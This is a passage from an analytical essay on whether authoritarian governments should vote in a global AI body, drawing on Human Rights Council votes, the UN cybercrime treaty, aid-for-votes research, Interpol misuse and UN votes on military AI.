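Authoritarian governments cast most of the 19 votes against the debate, but they could not have won alone. Indonesia and Namibia also voted against it. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, all electoral democracies at the time, abstained, and if they had voted yes, the debate would have gone ahead by 20 votes to 19. Somalia, whose citizens have not chosen their leaders in a direct national election for decades, voted in favour. Lang and Steinert see the vote as an example of Chinese influence, which it probably is, but that influence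 worked through democracies as well.

A year earlier the Council had stopped its own investigation of the war in Yemen. An expert group had reported violations by the Yemeni government, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Houthi authorities. According to Jordaan, Saudi Arabia opposed extending the group's mandate after its 2018 report listed the Saudi crown prince among those involved in the war. The Council extended the mandate three times, then voted down a further extension in 2021, the first time it had defeated a resolution.

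The investigations that the Council approved outnumber these failures. The table gives the votes on some of the contested decisions. The last column shows yes votes as a share of yes and no votes, because abstentions don't count toward the result.

| Decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, extend expert group (2018) | 21 | 8 | 18 | 72% |
| Nicaragua, report on abuses (2019) | 23 | 3 | 21 | 88% |
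| Philippines, report on abuses (2019) | 18 | 14 | 15 | 56% |
| Yemen, extend expert group (2019) | 22 | 12 | 11 | 65% |
| Yemen, extend expert group (2021) | 18 | 21 | 7 | 46% |
| Xinjiang, hold a debate (2022) | 17 | 19 | 11 | 47% |
| Iran, fact-finding mission (2022) | 25 | 6 | 16 | 81% |
| Sudan, fact-finding mission (2023) | 19 | 16 | 12 | 54% |

Six of these eight passed, but only the one on Iran had the support of more than half the Council's 47 members. Governments that would not vote for an investigation could let it happen by abstaining. Under a two-thirds rule, the Council would also have rejected the Philippines report, the 2019 extension on Yemen and the mission to Sudan. The simple-majority rule probably did more than the membership criteria to keep the Council working.

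The Human Rights Council made some of its strongest decisions without a vote. In 2013 it set up a commission of inquiry into North Korea by consensus, and a year later the commission reported crimes against humanity. China was not a member in 2013 because it had reached the limit of two consecutive terms. In 2017 the Council agreed by consensus to open an investigation into Myanmar after abuses against the Rohingya minority. China, a member again by then, dissociated itself from the decision but did not force a vote.

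The Assembly has suspended a member of the Council twice. It elected Libya in 2010 with 155 votes and suspended it without a vote in March 2011, while Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. In April 2022 it suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Both governments had caused scandals that other states could not ignore. Nobody has seriously tried to suspend China, and a two-thirds vote against it is hard to imagine.

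A seat does not always protect the government that holds it. According to CIVICUS, the Council renewed its scrutiny of Burundi, Afghanistan, Russia, Sudan and Venezuela in the autumn of 2026, despite severe budget cuts and while Burundi was a member. The Assembly re-elected Burundi six days after the Council's session closed. CIVICUS adds that the Council ignored several other crises and that many members abstained on key votes to avoid taking sides.

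Alliances still affect which countries face investigation. African states sponsored the first resolution on Eritrea, in 2012, and for years the Council adopted strong resolutions on the country without a vote. In 2019, after Eritrea made peace with Ethiopia, the African sponsors withdrew, although Jordaan finds no improvement in Eritrea's human rights. The Netherlands took over as sponsor, and the investigation continued. By Meyerrose and Nooruddin's count, the Council took recorded votes on resolutions about 22 countries between 2006 and 2023, but none about China or Saudi Arabia.

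Governments that can't defeat an investigation often propose a weaker alternative. In 2017 the EU proposed extending the inquiry into Burundi, and the African Group responded with a plan to send three experts to offer technical assistance and work with Burundi's government. By then the inquiry's investigators, whom Burundi had refused to admit, had interviewed more than 500 people and identified government forces as the main perpetrators. In 2019 Iran and Russia tried the same approach on Venezuela, with a text that left accountability to the Venezuelan government. The Council adopted it, but in the same session also adopted a rival text from Peru, Canada and other American states that created an independent fact-finding mission. The weaker text did little harm there because members could vote for both.

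An investigation rarely stops the abuse it describes. Meyerrose and Nooruddin think its main threat to a government is that public condemnation will encourage the opposition at home. Governments evidently care about this, since Saudi Arabia fought a mandate whose investigators could only write reports.

### The United States, Israel and the empty seat

The United States stayed out of the Council at first, joined it in 2009 and left in June 2018, halfway through a term. Nikki Haley, its ambassador to the UN, had complained that more than half the members failed to meet basic standards by Freedom House's measure, and had unsuccessfully demanded new membership rules and an end to the focus on Israel. The Biden administration returned for a term from 2022 to 2024, and Donald Trump withdrew the country again in February 2025.

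The effect of these departures is hard to measure, but the Council kept scrutinising governments after the first one. In the following 18 months it adopted its first resolutions on Venezuela, Nicaragua and the Philippines, the last led by Iceland, which had won the seat the United States vacated. Support for resolutions on individual countries had begun falling years earlier, while the United States was a member, so its withdrawal can't have started the decline.

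When the United States is absent from the 47-member Human Rights Council, the loss of its vote is small, but the loss of its lobbying may matter more. Meyerrose and Nooruddin point to extensive evidence that the United States and its allies have influenced voting in UN bodies, so an American absence leaves more room for Chinese pressure. It also removes an example for other governments to follow. Under a separate procedure, every UN member, whether or not it sits on a rights body, is due for a review of its human rights record every four and a half years, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

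The complaint about Israel is well founded. Since 2007 the Council has had a permanent agenda item on Palestine and the other occupied Arab territories, and no other situation has one. From 2017 to 2019 it adopted 16 resolutions on Israel, ten on Syria and six on Myanmar. About a third of the recorded votes on individual countries that Meyerrose and Nooruddin counted (78 of 229) concerned Israel. Many governments that condemn Israel are much less willing to condemn other countries. In 2018, according to Jordaan, African members voted for resolutions on Israel 76 percent of the time and for resolutions on other countries 23 percent of the time.

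Defenders of the permanent item reply that Israel has occupied Palestinian territory since 1967 and that Palestinians have few other places to complain because American vetoes block action in the Security Council. That is a good reason to keep investigating Israel, but a weaker one for a permanent agenda item, which other long conflicts lack. Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, criticised the item when the Human Rights Council adopted it.

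The Council's bias against Israel is also a poor argument against authoritarian members in particular, because some democracies share it. South Africa voted for every resolution on Israel during its terms on the Council, while authoritarian Rwanda supported three of the 16 during its term and abstained on the rest. A Council of democracies might pass fewer resolutions on Israel, but it would still have its permanent agenda item on the country if its members voted as South Africa did.

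### From condemning governments to controlling a technology

The Council investigates and condemns governments, but an AI body with decision rights might allocate computing power, permit the release of a model or forbid a training run, so votes on it would matter more. A government can refuse to admit the Council's investigators, as Burundi did, and lose little except reputation, but a government that wants chips from a common pool has to win the vote. If Chinese loans are correlated with votes on the Council, which can only embarrass governments, then members of a body that hands out something valuable should expect both Washington and Beijing to bargain much harder for their votes.

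A blocked vote would also have a different effect in an AI body. When a proposal fails in the Council, an abuse goes uninvestigated, so obstruction helps the abuser. In an AI body, the effect would depend on whether AI development was allowed by default. If developers could train any system unless the members forbade it, a group of governments that blocked decisions would leave developers free, including American ones. If developers needed a permit first, the same group could stop a release that everyone else wanted.

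Governments' motives on the Human Rights Council would only partly carry over to decisions about AI. On the Council, a repressive government votes on conduct like its own, and Lang and Steinert chose it as the place where they would most expect an illiberal power to succeed. The closest parallels in AI are decisions about what a model may say on politics, or whether a government may use it to track dissidents, and a record of repression probably predicts votes on those about as well as it does on the Council. However, most authoritarian governments have no frontier AI developer to protect. We can't predict how Burundi would vote on a limit to training runs in China or California from its reasons for opposing an inquiry into Burundi.

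Any AI body with limited seats and regional quotas would have nearly the same problem with uncontested elections. A body that admitted every state would avoid the problem, but it would not screen its members. The obvious remedy is to set membership conditions based on how a country is governed, but the Council's criteria show that such conditions do little when voters have no alternative candidate.

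The tactic of proposing a softer substitute text would also carry over easily to AI negotiations. An AI treaty might offer a choice between inspectors with access to data centres and a programme of cooperation and technical assistance. Both would sound reasonable to a delegate whose country has no data centres, and developing democracies have good reasons to want the assistance. The Human Rights Council could adopt both texts on Venezuela because neither cancelled the other. If an AI agreement combined inspections and assistance in a single text, a government could offer to stop objecting to the assistance in return for removing the inspections.

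## Could a government turn a vote over AI against its own citizens?

A vote over AI would make a government's repression worse only if it gave the government something from abroad, such as money, equipment, a respectable excuse, or help from foreign police and companies. Existing international bodies offer a precedent for each. In some cases the government needed its vote to get these things, and in others it only had to be a member.

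### Treaties that spread surveillance

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the closest precedent for an AI treaty. *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum, 2026) calls it the first UN treaty on the use and impact of technology on society. Russia proposed it, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open negotiations.

The Council of Europe had already drawn up a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, in the late 1990s, and 81 countries are now party to it. According to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*, Russia wanted to replace it with a treaty closer to its idea of a state-controlled internet. During the talks, Russia, China, Iran and India pressed for a long list of extra offences, including speech that a government considers extremist or a threat to national security.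 A coalition of democracies kept these out, and on the last day Iran failed to remove the remaining human rights safeguards. The UN General Assembly adopted the text by consensus in December 2024.

The treaty's text still worries human rights organisations. According to Human Rights Watch's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Primed for Abuse* (2024), it obliges each party to create broad electronic surveillance powers and use them on a wide range of crimes, including some that have nothing to do with computers. It also provides for cross-border cooperation on any "serious crime", which means any offence that carries at least four years in prison under each country's own law, according to an earlier article in Just Security.

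If a government punishes insulting the president with five years in prison, the insult counts as a serious crime under the treaty, and the government can ask another party for the suspect's messages through a network that runs around the clock. The other party may refuse if it thinks the request discriminates on grounds such as religion or political opinion. The suspect's safety therefore depends on which country holds the messages. Sweden, which has signed, would probably refuse to help jail a journalist, but Belarus, which has also signed, might agree.

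Nobody has abused the convention yet, because it is not in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and by May 2026 it had 76 signatories but only three ratifications, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register. V-Dem counts all three as autocracies. Qatar declared that it would not be bound by three articles, which cover child abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. None of the three opted out of the surveillance powers. All three rejected the clause that lets the International Court of Justice settle disputes. States of all kinds commonly make this reservation, but it would make misuse harder to challenge.

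This record supports part of the objection. An authoritarian government started the process with the votes of well under half the UN's members, and the democracies then felt obliged to join. States may begin negotiating an additional protocol in 2027, when the rejected speech offences could return. But the EU, France and the United Kingdom signed partly because their own police want electronic evidence from abroad. They did so after a dozen organisations had urged states to refuse in epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). UN officials maintain that the convention protects rights, while Raman Jit Singh Chima of the campaign group Access Now warned that it risks "validating cyber authoritarianism", according to TechRepublic's *UN's First Global Cybercrime Treaty Sparks Debate Over Privacy and Surveillance*.

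The cybercrime convention suggests that the most useful AI rule for a repressive government would be one that binds foreign developers. Such a government can already censor companies on its own territory and read their records, but it has much less control over a foreign chatbot that its citizens reach through a connection that hides their location. A treaty could require developers everywhere to keep users' conversations and hand them over on request, or to make their models follow the law of the user's country on political questions. Supporters could present either rule as a measure against crime or as respect for sovereignty. *Defending The Global Human Rights System From Authoritarian Assault* (Inboden, 2023) describes how China already promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each government should control online content within its borders.

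### Standards written by whoever turns up

Governments can also spread surveillance through technical standards, which attract far less attention than treaties. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, based on leaked documents, that three Chinese companies, ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, had proposed standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union. Human rights campaigners said the proposals read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019).

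ITU standards matter most in countries with few engineers of their own. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* explains that developing nations adopt these standards as policy more often than others do. If a ministry copies one into its rules for buying cameras, the companies that wrote it have an advantage because their products already comply. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes seeking this advantage as a long-standing Chinese approach to many technologies. It looked more sinister in facial recognition because the industry had grown partly by supplying the surveillance of Uyghurs.

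The evidence covers what the companies proposed, and nobody has measured how much repression followed. The companies relied more on drafts and expertise than on China's vote, since the ITU's standards are voluntary and its technical groups usually work by consensus. A global body that set tests for AI systems could be influenced in the same way even if China had no vote, as long as Chinese engineers could submit proposals and other countries sent few engineers.

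### Selling the vote

A government that wants another country's vote can pay for it with aid. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) estimated the value of the ten rotating seats on the UN Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and war. They compared the American aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what the same countries received at other times between 1946 and 2001. Aid was 59 percent higher during membership. The average country in their data received about $26 million a year at 1996 prices, so the increase would be worth roughly $16 million a year.

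The timing of the extra aid counts against two innocent explanations, that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs and that a country of growing importance attracts both votes and aid. Aid rose in the year a country won its election, stayed up for the two-year term and then fell back, although the country's needs had not gone away. Kuziemko and Werker also sorted years into quiet and busy ones by the number of *New York Times* articles about the Council. Members received almost nothing extra in quiet years, but in the busiest their American aid rose by nearly 170 percent. A country's growing importance is unlikely to explain that difference, because governments campaign for seats years ahead and can't know whether a war will come up during their term.

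Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 percent on average, which could be due to chance, but by about 50 percent in busy years. The increase seems to have come mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. The United States has also used threats, and it cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

*Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) examines what happened next in the countries that received the money, by comparing Council members with similar countries that had not won seats. Over the two-year term and the two years after it, members' economies shrank by 3.5 percent relative to the others. Members also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the damage was worst in countries that were not democracies to begin with. The paper's explanation is that a donor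 paying for a vote has little reason to ask how the ruler spends the money, so the ruler can use it to keep supporters loyal.

This is the most direct evidence that a seat in an international body can hurt the people it is supposed to represent, though the association looks better established than its cause, which is disputed. Critics found that the harm remained after they accounted for aid, and argued that aid therefore could not explain it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that the finding was consistent with their theory.

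The buyer in these studies was the United States. Inboden reports that China also offers generous aid to countries that vote its way on human rights, and threatens to shut those that resist out of its economy. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) found that larger donors are also more likely to be elected to the Council. A vote in an AI body of 193 countries would usually be worth less than one of the Council's fifteen votes on a question of war. But if the body could stop a training run worth billions of dollars, the price of a vote might rise a good deal when the count was close.

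A government could also sell its vote for computing power or a capable language model, which may be worse for its citizens' safety than selling it for cash. Money has to pass through several hands before it funds repression, while computing power and a model can go straight to the police. A model can read far more intercepted messages than any human staff could.

Developers currently have some power to stop governments from using AI against their own citizens. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government, including one whose user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. If a global body guaranteed every member state access to leading models, as a fair share of the benefits or in exchange for a vote, a developer that cut off an interior ministry might be breaking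 the rules. Many developing countries want guaranteed access for good reasons, such as fear of another sudden shutdown, so the guarantee would need to cover hospitals and schools without covering the secret police.

### Shared channels and exiles

Citizens who leave a country are harder for its government to silence, and governments have misused international cooperation for years to pursue them. Interpol, through which 196 countries' police forces share information, circulates red notices, which ask police everywhere to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. Its constitution forbids political cases and its staff check requests, but a government can describe a dissident as a terrorist or a fraudster.

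In two cases Interpol's safeguard worked, but too late to prevent months or years of detention. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested, although Australia had recognised him as a refugee. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019. In July 2021 Morocco arrested the Uyghur activist Idris Hasan on a notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled it a few weeks later, but he stayed in prison until 2025.

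Neither Bahrain nor China had to win a vote to do this, since any member's police can send a request. Interpol's members do vote for its president, and in 2021 they elected Ahmed Naser al-Raisi of the United Arab Emirates. Former detainees had accused him of responsibility for their torture, an accusation the Emirates rejected. But the president does not run the organisation day to day, and the misuse of notices began long before al-Raisi's term.

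Authoritarian governments also cooperate in smaller groups. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) examines the 29 most authoritarian regional organisations and finds that 24 had committed their members to police cooperation and 23 to combating terrorism. Some members label peaceful opponents as terrorists. The paper also cites a Freedom House count of 608 cases in which 31 governments had pursued people in 79 other countries.

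An AI body could easily create a similar channel. Developers and governments already have reasons to share warnings about people who use models for fraud or cyberattacks. If a global body ran a common list, any government with access to it could report an exiled blogger as a hacker, even without a vote in the body. Several companies might then close the blogger's accounts before anyone looked into the report.

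A vote would help a government keep its critics out of the AI body. Inboden (2023) says in *Five Questions on Countering Authoritarian Influence in the UN Human Rights System* that repressive governments use their UN votes to block civil society organisations, and that some harass citizens who report abuses to the UN. An AI body would need to hear from such critics, because exiles and local journalists are often the first to notice a new surveillance system. If member states voted on which organisations could attend, the governments running those systems would help decide whether their victims were heard.

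### Does membership keep dictators in power?

A seat also brings prestige. State television can show a minister helping to decide the future of AI alongside the world's leading powers, and viewers may conclude that their government is respected abroad, or that opposing it is hopeless. *Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown* points to a growing body of research on how authoritarian governments use international organisations to strengthen stability at home. Most of this research looks at membership as a whole, because prestige is hard to measure separately.

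In one of the larger tests, Cottiero and Haggard calculated how undemocratic each authoritarian country's fellow members were, on average, across all its regional organisations in each year from 1951 to 2010. They then compared this with changes in the country's own democracy score. They used a statistical correction for the kind of country that joins such organisations, because rulers who dislike democracy may choose like-minded partners. When fellow members were one standard deviation more authoritarian, a fairly large difference, the country's score was about 0.07 points lower on a ten-point scale after one year, 0.18 after three and 0.31 after five.

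Those changes are small, but they accumulate. The researchers found no such link among democracies. The link also disappeared when they gave richer members more weight, which they attributed to the concentration of wealth in democracies. Sharing more organisations with Russia was associated with falling democracy scores, and sharing more with China with rising ones, so a powerful autocracy's presence doesn't have a uniform effect.

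When mass protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose six members are all monarchies, sent in a Saudi-led force and promised Bahrain and Oman $10 billion each over ten years. About 20 of the 29 organisations had sent observers to members' elections, which can let a government get friendly neighbours to endorse a rigged result.

Maria Debre, a political scientist, calls such groups dictators' clubs. *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre, 2025) discusses how their members coordinate against movements for regime change. Her book covers 72 regional organisations and 119 autocratic regimes between 1945 and 2020, according to a review published by the CIA (2025). In earlier statistical work, she found that membership of more authoritarian organisations made an autocracy less likely to give way to democracy, but did not protect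 a ruler from a coup by rivals. That fits the idea that members protect each other against the public, since protests spread across borders more readily than coups.

Jon Pevehouse, an American political scientist, had reached the opposite result for a different kind of organisation. In *Democracy from Above* (2005) he found that autocracies were more likely to become democracies, and new democracies more likely to last, if they belonged to regional organisations made up mainly of democracies. Such organisations can attach conditions to membership and reassure business owners or army officers that a new government won't ruin them. The two findings are compatible, since both suggest that who the other members are matters more than membership itself.

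A universal AI body would be neither kind of organisation, because the UN's members divide almost evenly between democracies and autocracies. Cottiero and Haggard also left out bodies that regulate particular industries, since they did not expect governments to provide military or police support through them. Their results give little reason to think that a seat in a universal AI body would prolong a dictatorship. They give more reason to worry about an AI organisation made up mainly of autocracies, which could form if those governments were shut out of the universal one.

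Authoritarian members also tend to prefer weak organisations, because a strong one might act against them. In 2010 the leaders of the Southern African Development Community suspended its court after it ruled against Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe. An AI body with inspectors and binding powers would be riskier for such governments than one that only issues friendly statements, but they would try to weaken it for that reason.

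### Is a vote like the right to sell a country's oil?

The philosopher Thomas Pogge gave a more general reason to fear handing rights to whoever rules. *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) argues that many poor countries have bad governments partly because other states usually recognise a group that takes control of a country by force as its government. Recognition gives that group what Pogge calls the borrowing privilege and the resource privilege.

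Under the borrowing privilege, rulers can take out loans in the country's name, and later governments have to repay them, even if the money was spent on prisons. The resource privilege lets rulers sell the country's oil or minerals and give the buyer full legal ownership. Pogge compares this with a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse. The gang can sell the goods, but its buyers don't become the legal owners. When a junta overthrows an elected government and sells the country's oil, the buyers do become the legal owners, and courts around the world will protect their purchase. The privileges therefore help rulers pay for repression, make coups more rewarding, and leave the population to repay the loans. In later work, Pogge applied the same reasoning to the power to sign treaties and import arms.

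A vote over AI would resemble these privileges in that it would go to whoever controlled the capital, however they took power, and they could trade it. But the $16 million a year that came with a Security Council seat is tiny compared with an oil state's income, and a vote in a standards body is unlikely to motivate a coup. Buying a vote is also less reliable than buying oil, because the buyer gets only one small share in a decision that others may defeat.

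The effect on later governments is closer to Pogge's case. A new government can change its country's vote on most questions, but it can't undo the release of a model's weights. It may also find it hard to leave a treaty its predecessor signed, just as it can't easily refuse to repay its predecessor's loans.

A seat would closely resemble the resource privilege if it came with things the rulers could use or sell, such as a national allocation of computing power. A dictator could use that allocation for the police, or lease it to a foreign company and keep the proceeds. Governments can already license a nation's health records or fingerprints to a developer because other states and companies accept their signature. Pogge's argument is therefore a good one against unconditional shares in AI's benefits, but a weaker one against voting. Pogge also puts part of the blame on the buyers, many of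 them in democracies.

### What governments already do without a vote

The best-known study of AI and repression, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest from the 2010s. After protests, local police bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To test whether the purchases caused the decline, the researchers used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather increased protests by less in places that had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new software, for both government and commercial customers, and were more likely to export.

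That evidence comes from one unusually capable state and from cameras that are now old technology, so it can indicate how the mechanism works but not how strong it is today. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases of American AI showed no such pattern. *PYMNTS*, a trade publication, linked China's Belt and Road programme of infrastructure projects abroad to the supply of such systems in Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

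Democracies buy AI surveillance systems too. Steven Feldstein, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), found them in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined, including about half of the advanced democracies. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that governments of every kind are building AI into policing and administration, out of reach of courts and citizens, and that talk of AI falling into the hands of bad states misses this. His argument is theoretical and includes no count of cases, but it is a fair reason not to assume that only authoritarian governments would vote for surveillance.

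Language models offer a cheaper way to censor. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples, apparently meant to train a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Older systems relied on lists of forbidden words, which people learn to avoid, while a language model can detect a complaint that uses none of them. Censors can run such a model on their own computers, using weights that anyone can download.

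No international body approved any of this. A government that can pay for the equipment or download the weights can proceed whether or not it has a vote over frontier AI. The exception would be a government that needs a capability that only a few developers have and refuse to sell.

### Which routes depend on the vote

The table orders the routes by how much each one depends on a formal decision right, starting with the most dependent.

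| Route to repression | What the government needs | Does it need a vote? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the vote for money, chips or model access | A vote that another state wants | Yes | Strong that seats attract aid, disputed on why members then do worse |
| Keeping critics out of the body | Votes on who may attend | Yes | Reported at the UN, effect on AI untested |
| Treaties that spread surveillance or censorship | Allies in the drafting, then enough votes or general agreement | Mostly | One close precedent, with the worst proposals defeated |
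| Technical standards that favour surveillance products | Engineers and ready drafts | Hardly | Proposals documented, effects unmeasured |
| Pursuing exiles through shared channels | Membership | No | Well documented at Interpol |
| Prestige at home | A seat, even at a discussion forum | No | Modest, and mostly about clubs of autocracies |
| Buying or building surveillance AI | Money and a willing supplier, or downloadable weights | No | Strong for China, growing elsewhere |

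The best-documented harm to individuals comes from routes near the bottom. Taking away Bahrain's vote at Interpol would not have protected al-Araibi, and excluding a government from an AI body would not stop it from using cameras it has already bought. Excluding it from a shared list of suspected hackers would help, but a body can withdraw that access without taking away the government's vote.

The routes that need a vote would become more dangerous as the body gained power. The worst outcome would be a rule forcing foreign developers to censor or report their users, since few governments can achieve that today. Authoritarian governments hold about 87 of the UN's 193 seats, so they probably couldn't pass such a rule alone. In the cybercrime talks, democracies united against the speech offences but accepted surveillance powers that their own police wanted. A rule requiring developers to keep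 conversations for criminal investigations would probably win support from both authoritarian governments and democracies.

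## Would authoritarian governments block safety measures?

A minority of governments can be enough to stop an AI body from acting. How large the minority must be depends on the voting rule, and whether blocking a measure makes AI safer or more dangerous depends on what the rules allow when a vote fails. The direct evidence on how authoritarian governments would use this power comes from weapons talks and the creation of advisory bodies, because the world's states have not yet voted on a binding limit on civilian frontier AI.

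### How many states it takes

Under a two-thirds rule, more than a third of the states voting yes or no can block a measure. If all 193 UN members vote, 65 states are enough to block it. Blocking takes 97 states under a simple majority rule and one under consensus.

Abstentions reduce the number of no votes needed to block a proposal. Only 136 states voted yes or no on Russia's AI draft in November 2026, so 46 could have defeated it if it had needed two-thirds of those votes. Some bodies instead require two-thirds of all their members. A proposal then needs 129 yes votes, and abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

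The 87 UN members that V-Dem classifies as autocracies have 22 more votes than they need to block a two-thirds decision. About three-quarters of them would have to vote the same way to block one without support from democracies. Fewer would be enough if some democracies joined them, as Indonesia and Namibia did over Xinjiang in the Human Rights Council.

### What happens when a vote fails

Suppose two bodies have the same 193 members and both require a two-thirds vote. One bans training runs above a certain size unless the members approve them, while the other allows every run unless the members forbid it.

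| | Banned unless two-thirds approve | Allowed unless two-thirds forbid |
|---|---|---|
| What members vote on | Permission | Prohibition |
| Result if 65 vote no | The run does not start | The run goes ahead |
| Votes a developer's supporters need | 129 | 65 |
| Votes a developer's opponents need | 65 | 129 |

People who fear obstruction usually have the right-hand column in mind, where authoritarian governments could protect reckless development. Under the rule in the left-hand column, a system needs 129 votes for approval. Authoritarian governments have 87, so they could not push a dangerous system through on their own, but they could hold up one that everyone else considered safe. If every UN member outside V-Dem's list of autocracies supported an American company's application, it would have 106 votes and need 23 more from authoritarian governments. Each of those governments could ask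 for something in return, which is one reason to expect the United States to refuse to join such a body.

The UN Security Council has used both kinds of default, and Russia and China held vetoes each time. A panel of experts had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009, under a mandate that would lapse unless the Council renewed it. In March 2024, 13 of the 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the monitoring ended a month later.

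The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the default by having UN sanctions return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Its drafters chose this rule because they expected that Russia or China might protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China could not gather the votes to stop it, and the sanctions came back at the end of September. But both governments call the return invalid, and the rule has little effect on states that ignore it.

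An AI treaty could use different defaults for different decisions. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which favours requiring approval first. A pause on training that expired every year unless members renewed it would be as vulnerable to a blocked renewal as the North Korea panel was. A pause that lasted until two-thirds of members voted to lift it could continue after the danger had passed. The states drafting the treaty would have to agree on these defaults, and if they drafted by consensus, any one of them could block the agreement.

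### The votes on military AI

The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute, lists the states that did not support the Assembly's two main resolutions on military AI in December 2025. The table sorts them by V-Dem's classification.

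| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstained | Autocracies not in favour | Democracies not in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against: Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Russia. Abstained: China, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Against: Israel, United States. Abstained: Argentina, Poland |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against: Burundi, North Korea, Russia. Abstained: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia | Against: Israel, United States. Abstained: Argentina |

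Nine of the 87 autocracies voted no or abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, compared with four of the 85 democracies. Authoritarian governments were about twice as likely to withhold support, but few of them did. Even if all sixteen UN members that did not vote were autocracies, 62 authoritarian governments voted for the resolution.

Voting yes committed these governments to little. The resolution asked states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement and did not require any of them to give up a weapon. The tallies are stronger evidence that authoritarian governments are not a solid bloc than that they would accept real limits.

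Closeness to war seems to have mattered as well as regime type. A year earlier, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, all of which had reason to fear a Russian attack. India and Israel also abstained. Many of the states that did not support the resolution were investing heavily in military AI. By 2025 most of the frontline states had stopped abstaining, while the United States had moved from yes to no and Israel from abstaining to no. Bruun and colleagues attribute these last two changes partly to the new American administration. In 2026 the resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

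States were more divided over the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association reported that the resolution called on nuclear-armed states, among other things, to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States voted no. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Excluding abstentions, 93 percent of the votes were in favor. If approval had required two-thirds of all UN members, the resolution would have fallen 14 votes short, mainly because of abstentions.

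The American vote is odd because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration opposed the wider resolution on military AI because it objected to the UN's role. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called such efforts a gross violation of national sovereignty. It said it welcomed talks on the subject outside the UN.

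### Sovereignty, and who picks the experts

Iran has also appealed to the authority of states over AI, but it wanted governments to control the UN's work on AI, while the United States wanted the UN to have no control over AI at all. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that during the 2025 negotiations on the UN's scientific panel, Iran declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and that other governments quietly agreed.

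Even without a veto, governments could obstruct safety measures by controlling who the experts are. If governments chose the people who test AI systems, one could keep out a scientist likely to report a dangerous system built by its own companies. Under the compromise that the Assembly adopted by consensus, the Secretary-General runs an open nomination process and recommends the panel's members, and the Assembly then appoints them. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, it included the Russian nominee despite Ukraine's reservations about him.

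Rahimi-Midani says that civil society, academics and companies could take part in the negotiations only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. Democracies as well as autocracies attended the closed meetings, and Costa Rica and Spain led them.

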